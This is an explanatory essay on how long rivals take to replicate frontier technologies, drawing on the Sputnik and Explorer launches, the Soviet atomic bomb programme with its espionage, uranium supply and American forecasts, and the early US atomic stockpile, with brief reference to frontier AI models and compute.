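# How long rivals take to replicate frontier technologies, and what the lag implies for strategic advantage

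## What a replication lag measures

When a state or a company builds a powerful new technology, its rivals usually try to build one too. The replication lag is the time between the leader's first working example and a rival's first comparable one. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did. The United States put a satellite into orbit less than four months after the Soviet Union. During the lag, only the leader can use the technology or threaten to use it, so historians, economists and military planners have tried to work out what makes the lag long or short. The same question now applies to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date.

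A follower replicates a technology when it builds a comparable working version of something it knows another party already has. It may work from stolen drawings, or from its own ideas, knowing only that the leader has succeeded. In independent invention, the second party develops the technology on its own and would have done so even if the leader had never existed. The two are hard to distinguish in practice because rivals often start work before either has succeeded.

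Two later stages, fielding and adoption, should also be kept separate. A technology is fielded when it is in service in usable numbers, which can be years after a successful test. Adoption across an economy, when ordinary firms and households start using the technology, depends on price, training and habit as well as on whether anybody can build it. A country may build a technology quickly but adopt it slowly, or the reverse.

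### Three ways to time a lag

Replication lag usually means the time from the leader's first success to the follower's. It measures how long the leader had the technology to itself. It is a poor guide to how hard the technology is to build, because a rival that started late will look slow.

The follower's development time, from its serious start to its first success, is a better measure of how difficult a technology is to replicate. But a serious start is hard to date. Programmes begin with a memo, then a small study, then a budget, and the choice among those dates can change the measurement by years.

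The third way to measure the lag is from the leader's first success to the point when the follower has a useful quantity. A country that has tested one nuclear device does not yet have an arsenal. The quantity that is useful depends on the purpose, so anyone who quotes this figure has to state the purpose.

The replication lag and the development time fit together in a simple sum:

replication lag = starting delay + development time

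The starting delay is the time from the leader's first success to when the follower starts serious work. It is negative if the follower was already working seriously when the leader succeeded. A short lag can therefore mean that the technology was easy to replicate, or that it was hard but the follower started long before the leader succeeded.

Secrecy makes a replication lag harder to measure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, early in 1968, but kept it classified and did not announce it until 1970, according to the sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974). A lag counted from 1968 includes two years in which other laboratories did not know there was anything to replicate.

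### The first satellites

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957, and the United States launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958. The replication lag was 119 days, but the American satellite and rocket drew on work that began before Sputnik's launch.

The Soviet Union and the United States had each worked towards a satellite for years before launching one. *NASA's Origins & the Dawn of the Space Age*, a history from the US space agency, begins its Soviet account with the government's order of 20 May 1954 for the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev's design bureau to develop the R-7, an intercontinental missile. Six days later Korolev sent the government a colleague's report on satellites and pointed out that the R-7 could launch one. Wernher von Braun, who led the US Army's rocket engineers, proposed a minimum satellite vehicle in September 1954, according to NASA's history of the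 rival Navy programme.

In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. A committee then had to choose a rocket. The Army proposed one based on an existing missile. The Navy's Vanguard, according to NASA, existed only on paper but came with much better scientific instruments. The committee picked Vanguard. By some accounts, one member's absence through illness may have decided the vote.

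The two sides received news of each other's work, some of it wrong, but neither copied the other's hardware. American plans gave Korolev a deadline and an argument for money, as the historian Asif Siddiqi shows in *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*. In August 1955 Korolev proposed to launch just before the Geophysical Year opened. By late 1956 he was behind schedule, his engines were weaker than planned, and he had heard, wrongly, that the Americans had tried and failed to launch a satellite that September, when they had only tested a missile. Korolev put aside his scientific satellite of more than a tonne and won approval for a simple metal ball with a radio transmitter, which in its final form weighed 83.6 kilograms. The R-7 rocket failed on its first three flights in the summer of 1957 and succeeded on the fourth, in August.

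Von Braun's engineers had fired their enlarged rocket, the Jupiter-C, in September 1956 and quietly stored the hardware for later use. According to NASA's *Story of Explorer 1*, von Braun told the incoming defense secretary on the evening of Sputnik's launch that the Army could launch a satellite in 60 days, and his commanding general changed the estimate to 90 days. Vanguard's rocket failed in public on 6 December. NASA says the Army's satellite flew at the end of January, three months after the go-ahead.

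| Measure | Counted from | Time to Explorer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replication lag | Sputnik 1, 4 October 1957 | 119 days |
| Development time | Go-ahead to von Braun's team, late 1957 | about 3 months |
| Development time | Official start of Vanguard, 9 September 1955 | nearly 29 months |
| Development time | Von Braun's first proposal, September 1954 | about 40 months |

The three-month figure is the least informative, because the rocket was already in storage. If serious work began in September 1955, the American starting delay was about minus 25 months and the development time about 29 months, which add up to the four-month lag.

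It is harder to say when the United States had a useful quantity of satellites, since the first ones were experiments. It caught up quickly in number, with five successful launches in 1958 against three Soviet satellites in 1957 and 1958 together. But it was still behind in weight. Explorer 1 weighed about 14 kilograms, while Sputnik 2, launched in November 1957, weighed 508. Weight mattered because it indicated what else the Soviet R-7 rocket could carry.

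Even the order of the two launches was partly a matter of choice, so the 119-day lag reflects American priorities more than American ability. Siddiqi judges that the United States could have launched by early 1957 without institutional and political obstacles. Eberhard Rees claimed that the Army could have beaten the Soviet Union by about half a year, though as von Braun's colleague he was hardly a neutral witness. In May 1957, five months before the Soviet launch, President Eisenhower was mainly complaining about Vanguard's cost.

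### How knowledge reaches a rival

The easiest thing for a follower to get is proof that the technology works. The builders of the first atomic bomb did not have it. Three committees of the National Academy of Sciences studied whether a weapon was feasible before Roosevelt approved a large research effort in October 1941, and nobody achieved a chain reaction until December 1942. Later builders know that a bomb is possible, as Michael Aaron Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). Knowing that a technology works also keeps people trying when their own attempts fail. A physicist who built helium–neon lasers told Collins, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), that "if you didn't know that this laser could lase, you would never believe it".

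Publication conveys more than that, sometimes much more. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of the subject, to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified material. The experiment tested only design, so the physicists did not have to make plutonium.

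People take their skills with them when they move. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but builders elsewhere often could not get their machines to work without one of his students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build a cyclotron.

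A rival can also buy or capture an example of the technology and take it apart. In 1945, Soviet engineers searched Germany for the remains of the V-2 missile (also called the A-4). Engineers can learn the dimensions and layout from such an object, but many of the steps used to make it leave no trace in the finished product.

Theft overlaps with all of these, since a spy may steal a document or a sample, or just report that a project has succeeded. The Soviet Union got plans of the American bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, but Dennis notes that it still had to create an entire nuclear industry.

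That industry provided materials and production capacity, which knowledge cannot replace. After a year, the American separation plants had produced only enough enriched uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Another uranium bomb would have had to wait until January 1946, even though the people waiting for the uranium already knew how to build the weapon. Capacity matters just as much for conventional arms. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony given in 2014 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributes the improvement in China's weapons to better manufacturing and access to foreign technology, some of it bought and some stolen. In AI the nearest equivalent is compute, the advanced chips used to train and run models. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu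 AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

Collins divides the knowledge that scientists pass on in person into five kinds. The first is concealed, either because the expert holds back a trick or because the journal has no room for it. The second goes unmentioned because the expert does not realise the learner needs it and the learner does not know to ask. The third has to be shown by pointing or touching. The fourth consists of habits that matter without either party noticing, and a visitor picks them up along with everything else. The fifth consists of abilities that people use without knowing how, much as they speak their native language. A stolen notebook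 may well contain the concealed tricks, but it will not contain habits whose importance their owner has never noticed.

Collins's main case is the measurement of how long sapphire crystals ring after being struck. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University reported extraordinarily long ringing times that laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could not match. In the summer of 1998, Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, still without getting a high reading. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a further week of work the group got the first high reading outside Moscow. A Glasgow physicist later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to missing tacit knowledge. Western scientists also doubted the Moscow figures and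 could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals.

The equipment for a TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins reported that no scientist had managed to build a TEA laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact and discussion.

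Weapons designers have had similar trouble. When the United States opened Livermore in 1952 as its second weapons laboratory, the new designers had access to everything that Los Alamos, the first, had on paper. Their first two tests failed, and one did not bring down the tower that held the device. Dennis attributes the failures to missing skill, but he also says that Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials. A laboratory that only copied existing designs might have done better, so the failures are weaker evidence of missing skill than they first appear.

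He also reports that the American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 good designers. Skill held by so few people can disappear. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation's work would be closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it.

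Dennis estimates that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. This fits the cases better than any claim of a lasting barrier. War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." But a follower can still acquire such a skill by practice, as the Soviet and British bomb-makers did.

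The barrier also weakens over time. Early users of PCR, a method for copying DNA, depended on technicians with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that laboratories can now buy. A follower who starts after that can skip work that earlier followers had to do.

### The selection problem

Well-known cases of replication are biased towards short lags. Historians write about Sputnik because there was a race, and in a race the follower has already started work when the leader finishes. The starting delay is then small or negative, which shortens the lag. The well-known cases rarely include technologies that a rival ignored, or followers who tried and never finished, such as Iraq, whose bomb programme ended after the Gulf War of 1991. An average of completed lags excludes these unfinished attempts entirely.

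The opposite error is to treat an uncontested lead as evidence that a technology was hard to replicate. American leaders built the atomic bomb believing they were racing Germany, but Dennis notes that Germany decided against a project of that size at about the time Roosevelt first approved the American one. The American lead over Germany in 1945 therefore does not show how long a determined German effort would have taken. Dennis also says that only one side was competing in the race to the moon. That is contestable, since the Soviet Union had a secret crewed lunar programme, and the disagreement shows how easily an outsider can misjudge whether a rival is trying.

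A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *How common is it for one entity to have a 3+ year technological lead* draws the same distinction between a technological lead and ineffective competition, and adds that nobody can be sure of a three-year lead without knowing about every programme in the world, including the secret ones. So a long lag is good evidence that a technology is hard to replicate only if a follower with money and a motive was trying to replicate it for most of that time, and for many of the longest leads nobody has established that.

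## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1942 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the American test of 16 July 1945. Few replication lags are as well documented. American officials and scientists wrote down their forecasts of the date, and since the end of the Cold War historians have read the Soviet builders' papers and interviewed some of the builders. The builders also had a stolen description of the American bomb, so this is the standard case for studying how much time theft saves.

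### From Flyorov's letter to the crash programme

Soviet physicists had worked out much of the theory before Germany invaded in June 1941. The Stanford historian David Holloway describes a paper in which Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that an explosive chain reaction needed only about 10 kilograms of material (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). They started from an article that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published in 1940. Peierls and Otto Frisch drew on the same article for the memorandum that set off the British bomb project. The Soviet calculation stayed unpublished because the invasion all but stopped nuclear research.

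The physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. During the war he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He could not persuade his colleagues, so in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. It is unclear whether the letter changed anything by itself, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

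Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. In July 1941 the MAUD report, written by a British government committee, had concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The report reached Moscow that October, almost certainly through the British official John Cairncross. Nobody acted on it at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report.

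On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who had been protecting ships against magnetic mines, took charge of the work and in 1943 became head of the new Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow. He doubted that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the Soviet staff in 1943 at about 20 scientists and 30 support workers. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people. The American project employed about one in every thousand Americans at its peak.

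The Soviet project expanded greatly after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August, Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee for the bomb and a directorate to build the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to worry about the cost, although the country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that over 600,000 people were working on the project in some way by 1951. About half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium.

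The starting delay depends heavily on which of these decisions counts as a serious start. If the start is the directive of September 1942, the delay is about minus two years and ten months, and the development time is almost seven years. If it is the decree of August 1945, the delay is 35 days and the development time is four years and nine days. The later date fits the effort better, since the wartime laboratory was far too small to build a bomb, but it leaves out the theoretical work and reactor design that Kurchatov's group did during the war.

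### Reactors, plutonium and a copied bomb

Kurchatov followed the Americans in working on both uranium and plutonium bombs. The uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. A controlled chain reaction in a reactor turns some of the ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists can then extract. The Soviet enrichment plants ran into trouble and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so the first bomb had to use plutonium.

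Kurchatov had been designing an experimental reactor since 1943, but he did not have enough uranium or pure graphite to build it. He finally started it in Moscow in December 1946. Meanwhile, prisoners were putting up the building for a much larger production reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. That reactor started in June 1948, and a chemical plant was ready to extract the plutonium. More problems followed, and at one point the engineers had to shut the reactor down.

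Plutonium also complicates the design of the bomb. A uranium bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. Reactor-made plutonium emits so many neutrons from spontaneous fission that, in a gun design, the chain reaction would begin before the two pieces had fully come together, and most of the explosive energy would be lost. Plutonium bombs therefore use implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium are shaped to send a shock wave inwards from all sides, squeezing the metal before it can fly apart.

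The Soviet designers copied the American implosion weapon for their first bomb. Khariton, who ran the new weapons laboratory at Sarov from 1946, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose this design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. The copy was probably not exact, since an exact one would have been more expensive. Fear may also have made a design that had already worked more attractive. Scientists told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of who would be shot or imprisoned if the test failed, though Holloway doubts that the list existed.

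| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a large effort | October 1941 | 20 August 1945 | about 46 months |
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | December 1946 | about 48 months |
| First production reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | about 45 months |
| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 49 months |

The lag was very steady. Both countries took about 32 months from their first reactor to their first test. The Soviets were a few months faster than the Americans from the first reactor to the production reactor, and a few months slower from there to the test. Only the first row is uncertain, because the American effort grew in stages and has no clear start date. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* puts the American effort at three and a half years, which would mean it started at the beginning of 1942 and would cut the first lag to about 43 months.

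The Soviet Union was already nearly four years behind when it began serious work on the bomb, and then roughly matched the American pace. Stolen information and the knowledge that a bomb worked should have shortened the lag from one step to the next, while poor ore and wrecked industry should have lengthened it. The table is consistent with these effects roughly cancelling out, but it can't show how large either was.

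The project looked slow to Soviet leaders. Kurchatov first gave 1947 as the date for the bomb, but Beria had to write to Stalin that the builders could not meet that date.

### What American forecasters expected

The first forecasts of how long the American lead would last came before the first atomic test. In June 1945 a group of scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report to the American government on the political problems the bomb would cause. The Franck Report estimated that other nations might need three or four years from the first demonstration of the weapon to overcome the American head start. The group thought that Soviet scientists knew enough nuclear physics to retrace the American steps, and that it was unsafe to assume the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, would fail to find uranium.

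General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, gave three different estimates within three months of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried. In November he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy, and probably the full 20. His first estimate was by far the most accurate, because it implied about five years with a major effort if the science and industrial work could go on side by side.

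Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them perfectly capable of building a bomb. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years. In a 1946 article, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe considered what each candidate country would need, from a motive and scientific talent to industry and uranium, and estimated five years. But prominent physicists could also be badly wrong. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviet Union would need at least another four years and that he wouldn't be surprised if it had no bomb before 1970. J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the same year that it would not have one for a long time, a prediction he later called "a bad guess".

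The intelligence agencies' forecasts fell in the middle of the range. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's estimates from October 1946, when its analysts expected the bomb between 1950 and 1953. Further analysis led them by July 1948 to a more precise but less accurate forecast, with mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. They repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

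| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 1948 to 1949, counting from summer 1945 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably 1965 |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | about 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 |
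| CIA | 24 August 1949 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

Gordin warns against giving the better forecasters too much credit. Most of them did not specify whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 repeated it in 1947 and 1949, so their predicted date kept moving later. Gordin also finds that people with the most access to secret information tended to give the longest estimates.

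One CIA calculation came very close to the date of the first Soviet test. In June 1947 the analysts assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage the United States reached with its December 1942 reactor, and would continue at the American pace. This gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb. They were right about the pace, as the table of steps shows, but the Soviet reactor had started six months earlier than they supposed. With the correct start date, the same calculation would have given July 1949. The analysts discounted this worst case because of their beliefs about uranium.

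### Why Groves was wrong about ore and industry

Before the war, industry used uranium mainly to make a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it and most experts thought it was rare. Groves created a trust to buy up the supply. According to Gordin, it controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Ord puts the American and British share at about 90 percent of high-grade ore. The figures were secret, so outside forecasters didn't know them, which helps explain why Groves was more confident than they were.

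He wrongly assumed that the known uranium deposits were the only ones. American buyers had ore containing 50 percent uranium or more, while Soviet miners often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. But a state can use poor ore if it is willing to mine and process enough of it. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where their uranium would come from. Over the next year they found large deposits in the Ore Mountains, in their occupation zone in Germany. They also mined in Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, where they used prison labour.

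The CIA had good evidence of this and set it aside. According to Steury, a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld in East Germany reported in December 1946 that his plant was making very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal, and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers later showed some of the calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow. The analysts calculated that 30 tons a month was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

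At that rate the Soviet Union would have needed less than nine months to match the roughly 500 tonnes that the entire American plutonium programme had used. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which did not allow for so much ore, and concluded that the Soviet reactor programme must be going badly. After the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained that the agency had based its estimates of Soviet uranium entirely on geological reasoning.

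Groves's view of Soviet industry came from the companies that had built his plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes what their executives told him in the early summer of 1945. A DuPont official said that Soviet mechanics who had worked with his company at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death". He did not expect the Soviets to live long enough to complete a plant like Hanford, the American plutonium works, even with the blueprints. DuPont's president thought they would need at least four or five years if they had the basic plans. The vice president of Union Carbide estimated ten years for a gas diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pushing it as a gas through millions of very fine barriers.

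The estimates from the president of DuPont and his colleague at Union Carbide were too long, but not absurdly so. The Soviet Union started its production reactor less than three years after the decree of August 1945 and produced its first highly enriched uranium after about six. Neither estimate supported a figure of 20 years. In 1948 Groves was still arguing in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union would have needed a decade even with complete blueprints, partly because the drawings for Oak Ridge, the American enrichment site, would have weighed more than 230 tons.

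Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that the other side must do things the way one's own side did. The Soviet Union also worked on several routes at once, as the United States had, but it needed only one of them to succeed. Ord notes that the American plutonium process cost about a third as much as the uranium-235 process and produced more bombs. Soviet success with plutonium in 1949 therefore does not prove that the executives had greatly misjudged the difficulty of gas diffusion.

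Groves was also right about what would hold the Soviet programme back. Gordin points out that the uranium shortage, damaged industry and civilian needs slowed the bomb-makers most. But Groves did not account for Stalin's power to put the bomb ahead of feeding and housing people, use prisoners to build the plants, and take machinery from Central and Eastern Europe. Gordin thinks the physicists gave better dates partly by luck. They estimated how long the science would take, and state terror could speed up almost everything except the science.

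### What the spies passed on

None of the American forecasts explicitly accounted for espionage. Groves knew more than most about the Soviet efforts to penetrate his project but seems to have ignored them. The CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

A Soviet physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war recalled finding about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a collection of notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. The reports covered reactors and gas diffusion plants as well as the bomb.

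The most important source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. Fuchs told the Soviets about the spontaneous fission of plutonium, which Kurchatov's scientists couldn't have measured themselves because they had no plutonium. In June 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb, a month before the Americans tested it.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the same laboratory, also reported on implosion. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Hall and Fuchs used different couriers, so the American investigators who broke Fuchs's network never had a clear case against Hall. Beria feared planted information, and two independent spies were harder to dismiss than one. David Greenglass, a machinist, was a third source at Los Alamos. Historians identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, only recently. The Moscow Times'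 *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the two historians who found him were still waiting for American files that could show exactly what work he had done.

Kurchatov began seeing the stolen reports in late 1942, and the MAUD report convinced him that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. He wrote to a party official that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research" and made it possible to skip many laborious stages, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). He was not allowed to tell most of his scientists where the information came from. Some assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for extraordinary intuition.

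Khariton did see some of the material, but his designers had no guarantee that Fuchs's description was reliable, so they checked all of it with their own calculations and experiments. This checking took up part of the time that the stolen design might have saved.

### How much time the theft saved

Estimates of the time saved by espionage cluster around one or two years. Flyorov, long after his letter to Stalin, told a film-maker that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* includes an estimate that Fuchs brought the bomb forward by six months to two years. The Carnegie Corporation gives Holloway's view as "months or even years". These are all informed judgements, and none comes from a calculation that others could repeat.

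In the early 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their work had produced the bomb. Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov rejected this in *Soviet scientists speak out*, citing what Soviet nuclear physicists had done before 1941. In *The Khariton version* they again credited the bomb to the physicists rather than to intelligence. Both sides had reputations to defend, and Khariton's life's work was at stake. But he also admitted copying the American design, so he was hardly denying that the theft had mattered. He argued that even with the stolen information, the scientists had a great deal left to do.

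Vyacheslav Trubnikov, then the deputy head of Russian foreign intelligence, was on the other side of the quarrel but agreed with him. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reports that Trubnikov acknowledged the use of stolen information but insisted that Soviet physicists did most of the work. Intelligence officials do not often play down their own service's successes, so his statement is stronger evidence than a similar one from a physicist.

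In his interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway argues that the Soviet Union could understand and use the reports its spies stole because it had built up a strong community of physicists in the 1920s and 1930s. He thinks these physicists could have built a bomb without the reports, though "more slowly". A country without such people would have gained much less from the same documents.

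Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much time the espionage saved, because the Soviet scientists redid the work independently. He also points out that most of the labour in making a nuclear weapon goes into producing the fissile material. The spies supplied some information on how to do this, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of the process themselves. If so, the secrets stolen from Los Alamos concerned the smaller part of the work.

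The timetable partly supports him. The design laboratory opened in 1946, but the builders had no plutonium metal for a bomb until 1949, so the designers had about three years to work before it arrived. Los Alamos had developed implosion in about a year once it made this its main task, though with many more people and far better equipment. Some of the time that Fuchs's description saved the designers would not have brought the bomb sooner, because they would still have had to wait for plutonium.

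The information about spontaneous fission is harder to discount, and this one fact could have been worth more than many stolen drawings. Los Alamos discovered the problem in 1944, when it tested its first reactor-made plutonium, and had to abandon the plutonium gun it was developing. If the Soviet designers had discovered the problem only from their own reactor's plutonium, they might have found out in early 1949 that they had designed the wrong bomb. A redesign that took a year, as the American one did, would have moved the test into 1950. This is a rough guess, since a small sample might have warned them earlier.

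On 24 September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a better bomb of its own design, with a yield of 38 kilotons against about 20 for its copy of the American bomb. By then its designers clearly did not depend on Fuchs. If they could have reached this design without first building the copy, not having the stolen description would have delayed the first Soviet bomb by about two years at most. But they had learned a lot from building the copy, so the 1951 test is better evidence of their ability than of when they would have built a bomb on their own.

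The supply of uranium explains the timetable at least as well as espionage does. In May 1945 Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin searched Germany for nuclear material and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, this find alone saved a year on the first reactor. If that secondhand figure is right, the find saved about as much time as many people think Fuchs's spying did. The American army had removed another 1,000 tons from the part of Germany that was about to pass to the Soviet Union. Nobody has worked out how much sooner the Soviet reactors would have started if that uranium had still been there.

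Soviet scientists also learned from public information. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked, and they used it in choosing between possible methods. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown them that a bomb could work. An estimate of what the spies contributed has to exclude what the scientists learned from these two sources.

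On this evidence, it seems reasonable to estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, though the lower end is easier to defend. Without it, the test would have come between the summer of 1950 and the summer of 1951. That is close to the forecasts of Seitz and Bethe, Szilard, and the British Joint Intelligence Committee, none of which took espionage into account. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the British forecast rested on a mistaken view of Soviet uranium. Theft on this scale shortened the lag from five or six years to four, most of which still went to producing fissile material.

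### How the United States found out

The Soviet Union did not announce its test. Gordin attributes the silence to Soviet leaders' fear that news of a first bomb might provoke an American attack before they had built up a stockpile. Earlier, they had hinted that they already had the bomb. In November 1947, seven months before the production reactor started, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret".

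American agencies had no agents inside the Soviet Union who could report on the bomb programme, so they relied on air sampling. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had pushed for a system to detect distant nuclear explosions from the radioactive debris they leave in the atmosphere. On 3 September 1949 an Air Force weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up unusual radioactivity on its filters. Scientists at several laboratories, including the Naval Research Laboratory, analysed material from the air and rainwater and identified the products of a recent atomic explosion.

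President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, which astonished the Soviet government. The detection system had been ready only just in time. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, believes that without it the test might have remained secret and American planners could have kept relying on a monopoly that no longer existed.

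## What the United States did with its atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1953

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945 and has used none in war since. During those four years it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and it won few concessions from Stalin. American leaders may have held a winning weapon and chosen not to press their advantage, or the advantage may have been much smaller than outsiders supposed.

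### Bombs and aircraft

Only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew how many bombs the country had, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Even Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether there were five, fifty or five hundred. The Department of Energy has since published the figures in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

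| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year | Total yield in megatons (millions of tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 |

Some other published figures are higher. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists 32 bombs for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. Part of the gap may come from counting at different times of year, since the stockpile more than tripled between 1948 and 1949. By either count, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs for the first half of its monopoly.

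In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had parts for seven atomic bombs, none of them assembled, and a crew of about 40 needed roughly two days to put one together. Production was slow partly because the reactors at Hanford were wearing out and many scientists had left Los Alamos. In 1948 the Sandstone tests in the Pacific proved new designs that used less fissile material per bomb, and the stockpile then grew quickly.

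Aircraft were scarce too. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the early bombs, and the Air Force had 22 such aircraft available in 1947, according to Jacob Battle in a West Point publication. They belonged to Strategic Air Command, the long-range bombing force, which was at half strength after demobilisation. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs and did not give the airmen access to them. By January 1949 the command had more than 120 suitable aircraft and six bomb-assembly teams, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. By June 1950 it had more than 260 aircraft.

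### What planners thought an attack could achieve

In September 1945 the Army Air Forces sent General Groves a study of how many bombs the country should have. The planners wanted at least 123 and ideally 466. Groves (1945), in *Atomic Bomb Production*, replied that the number was excessive. The stockpile passed 123 only in 1949 and 466 only in 1952.

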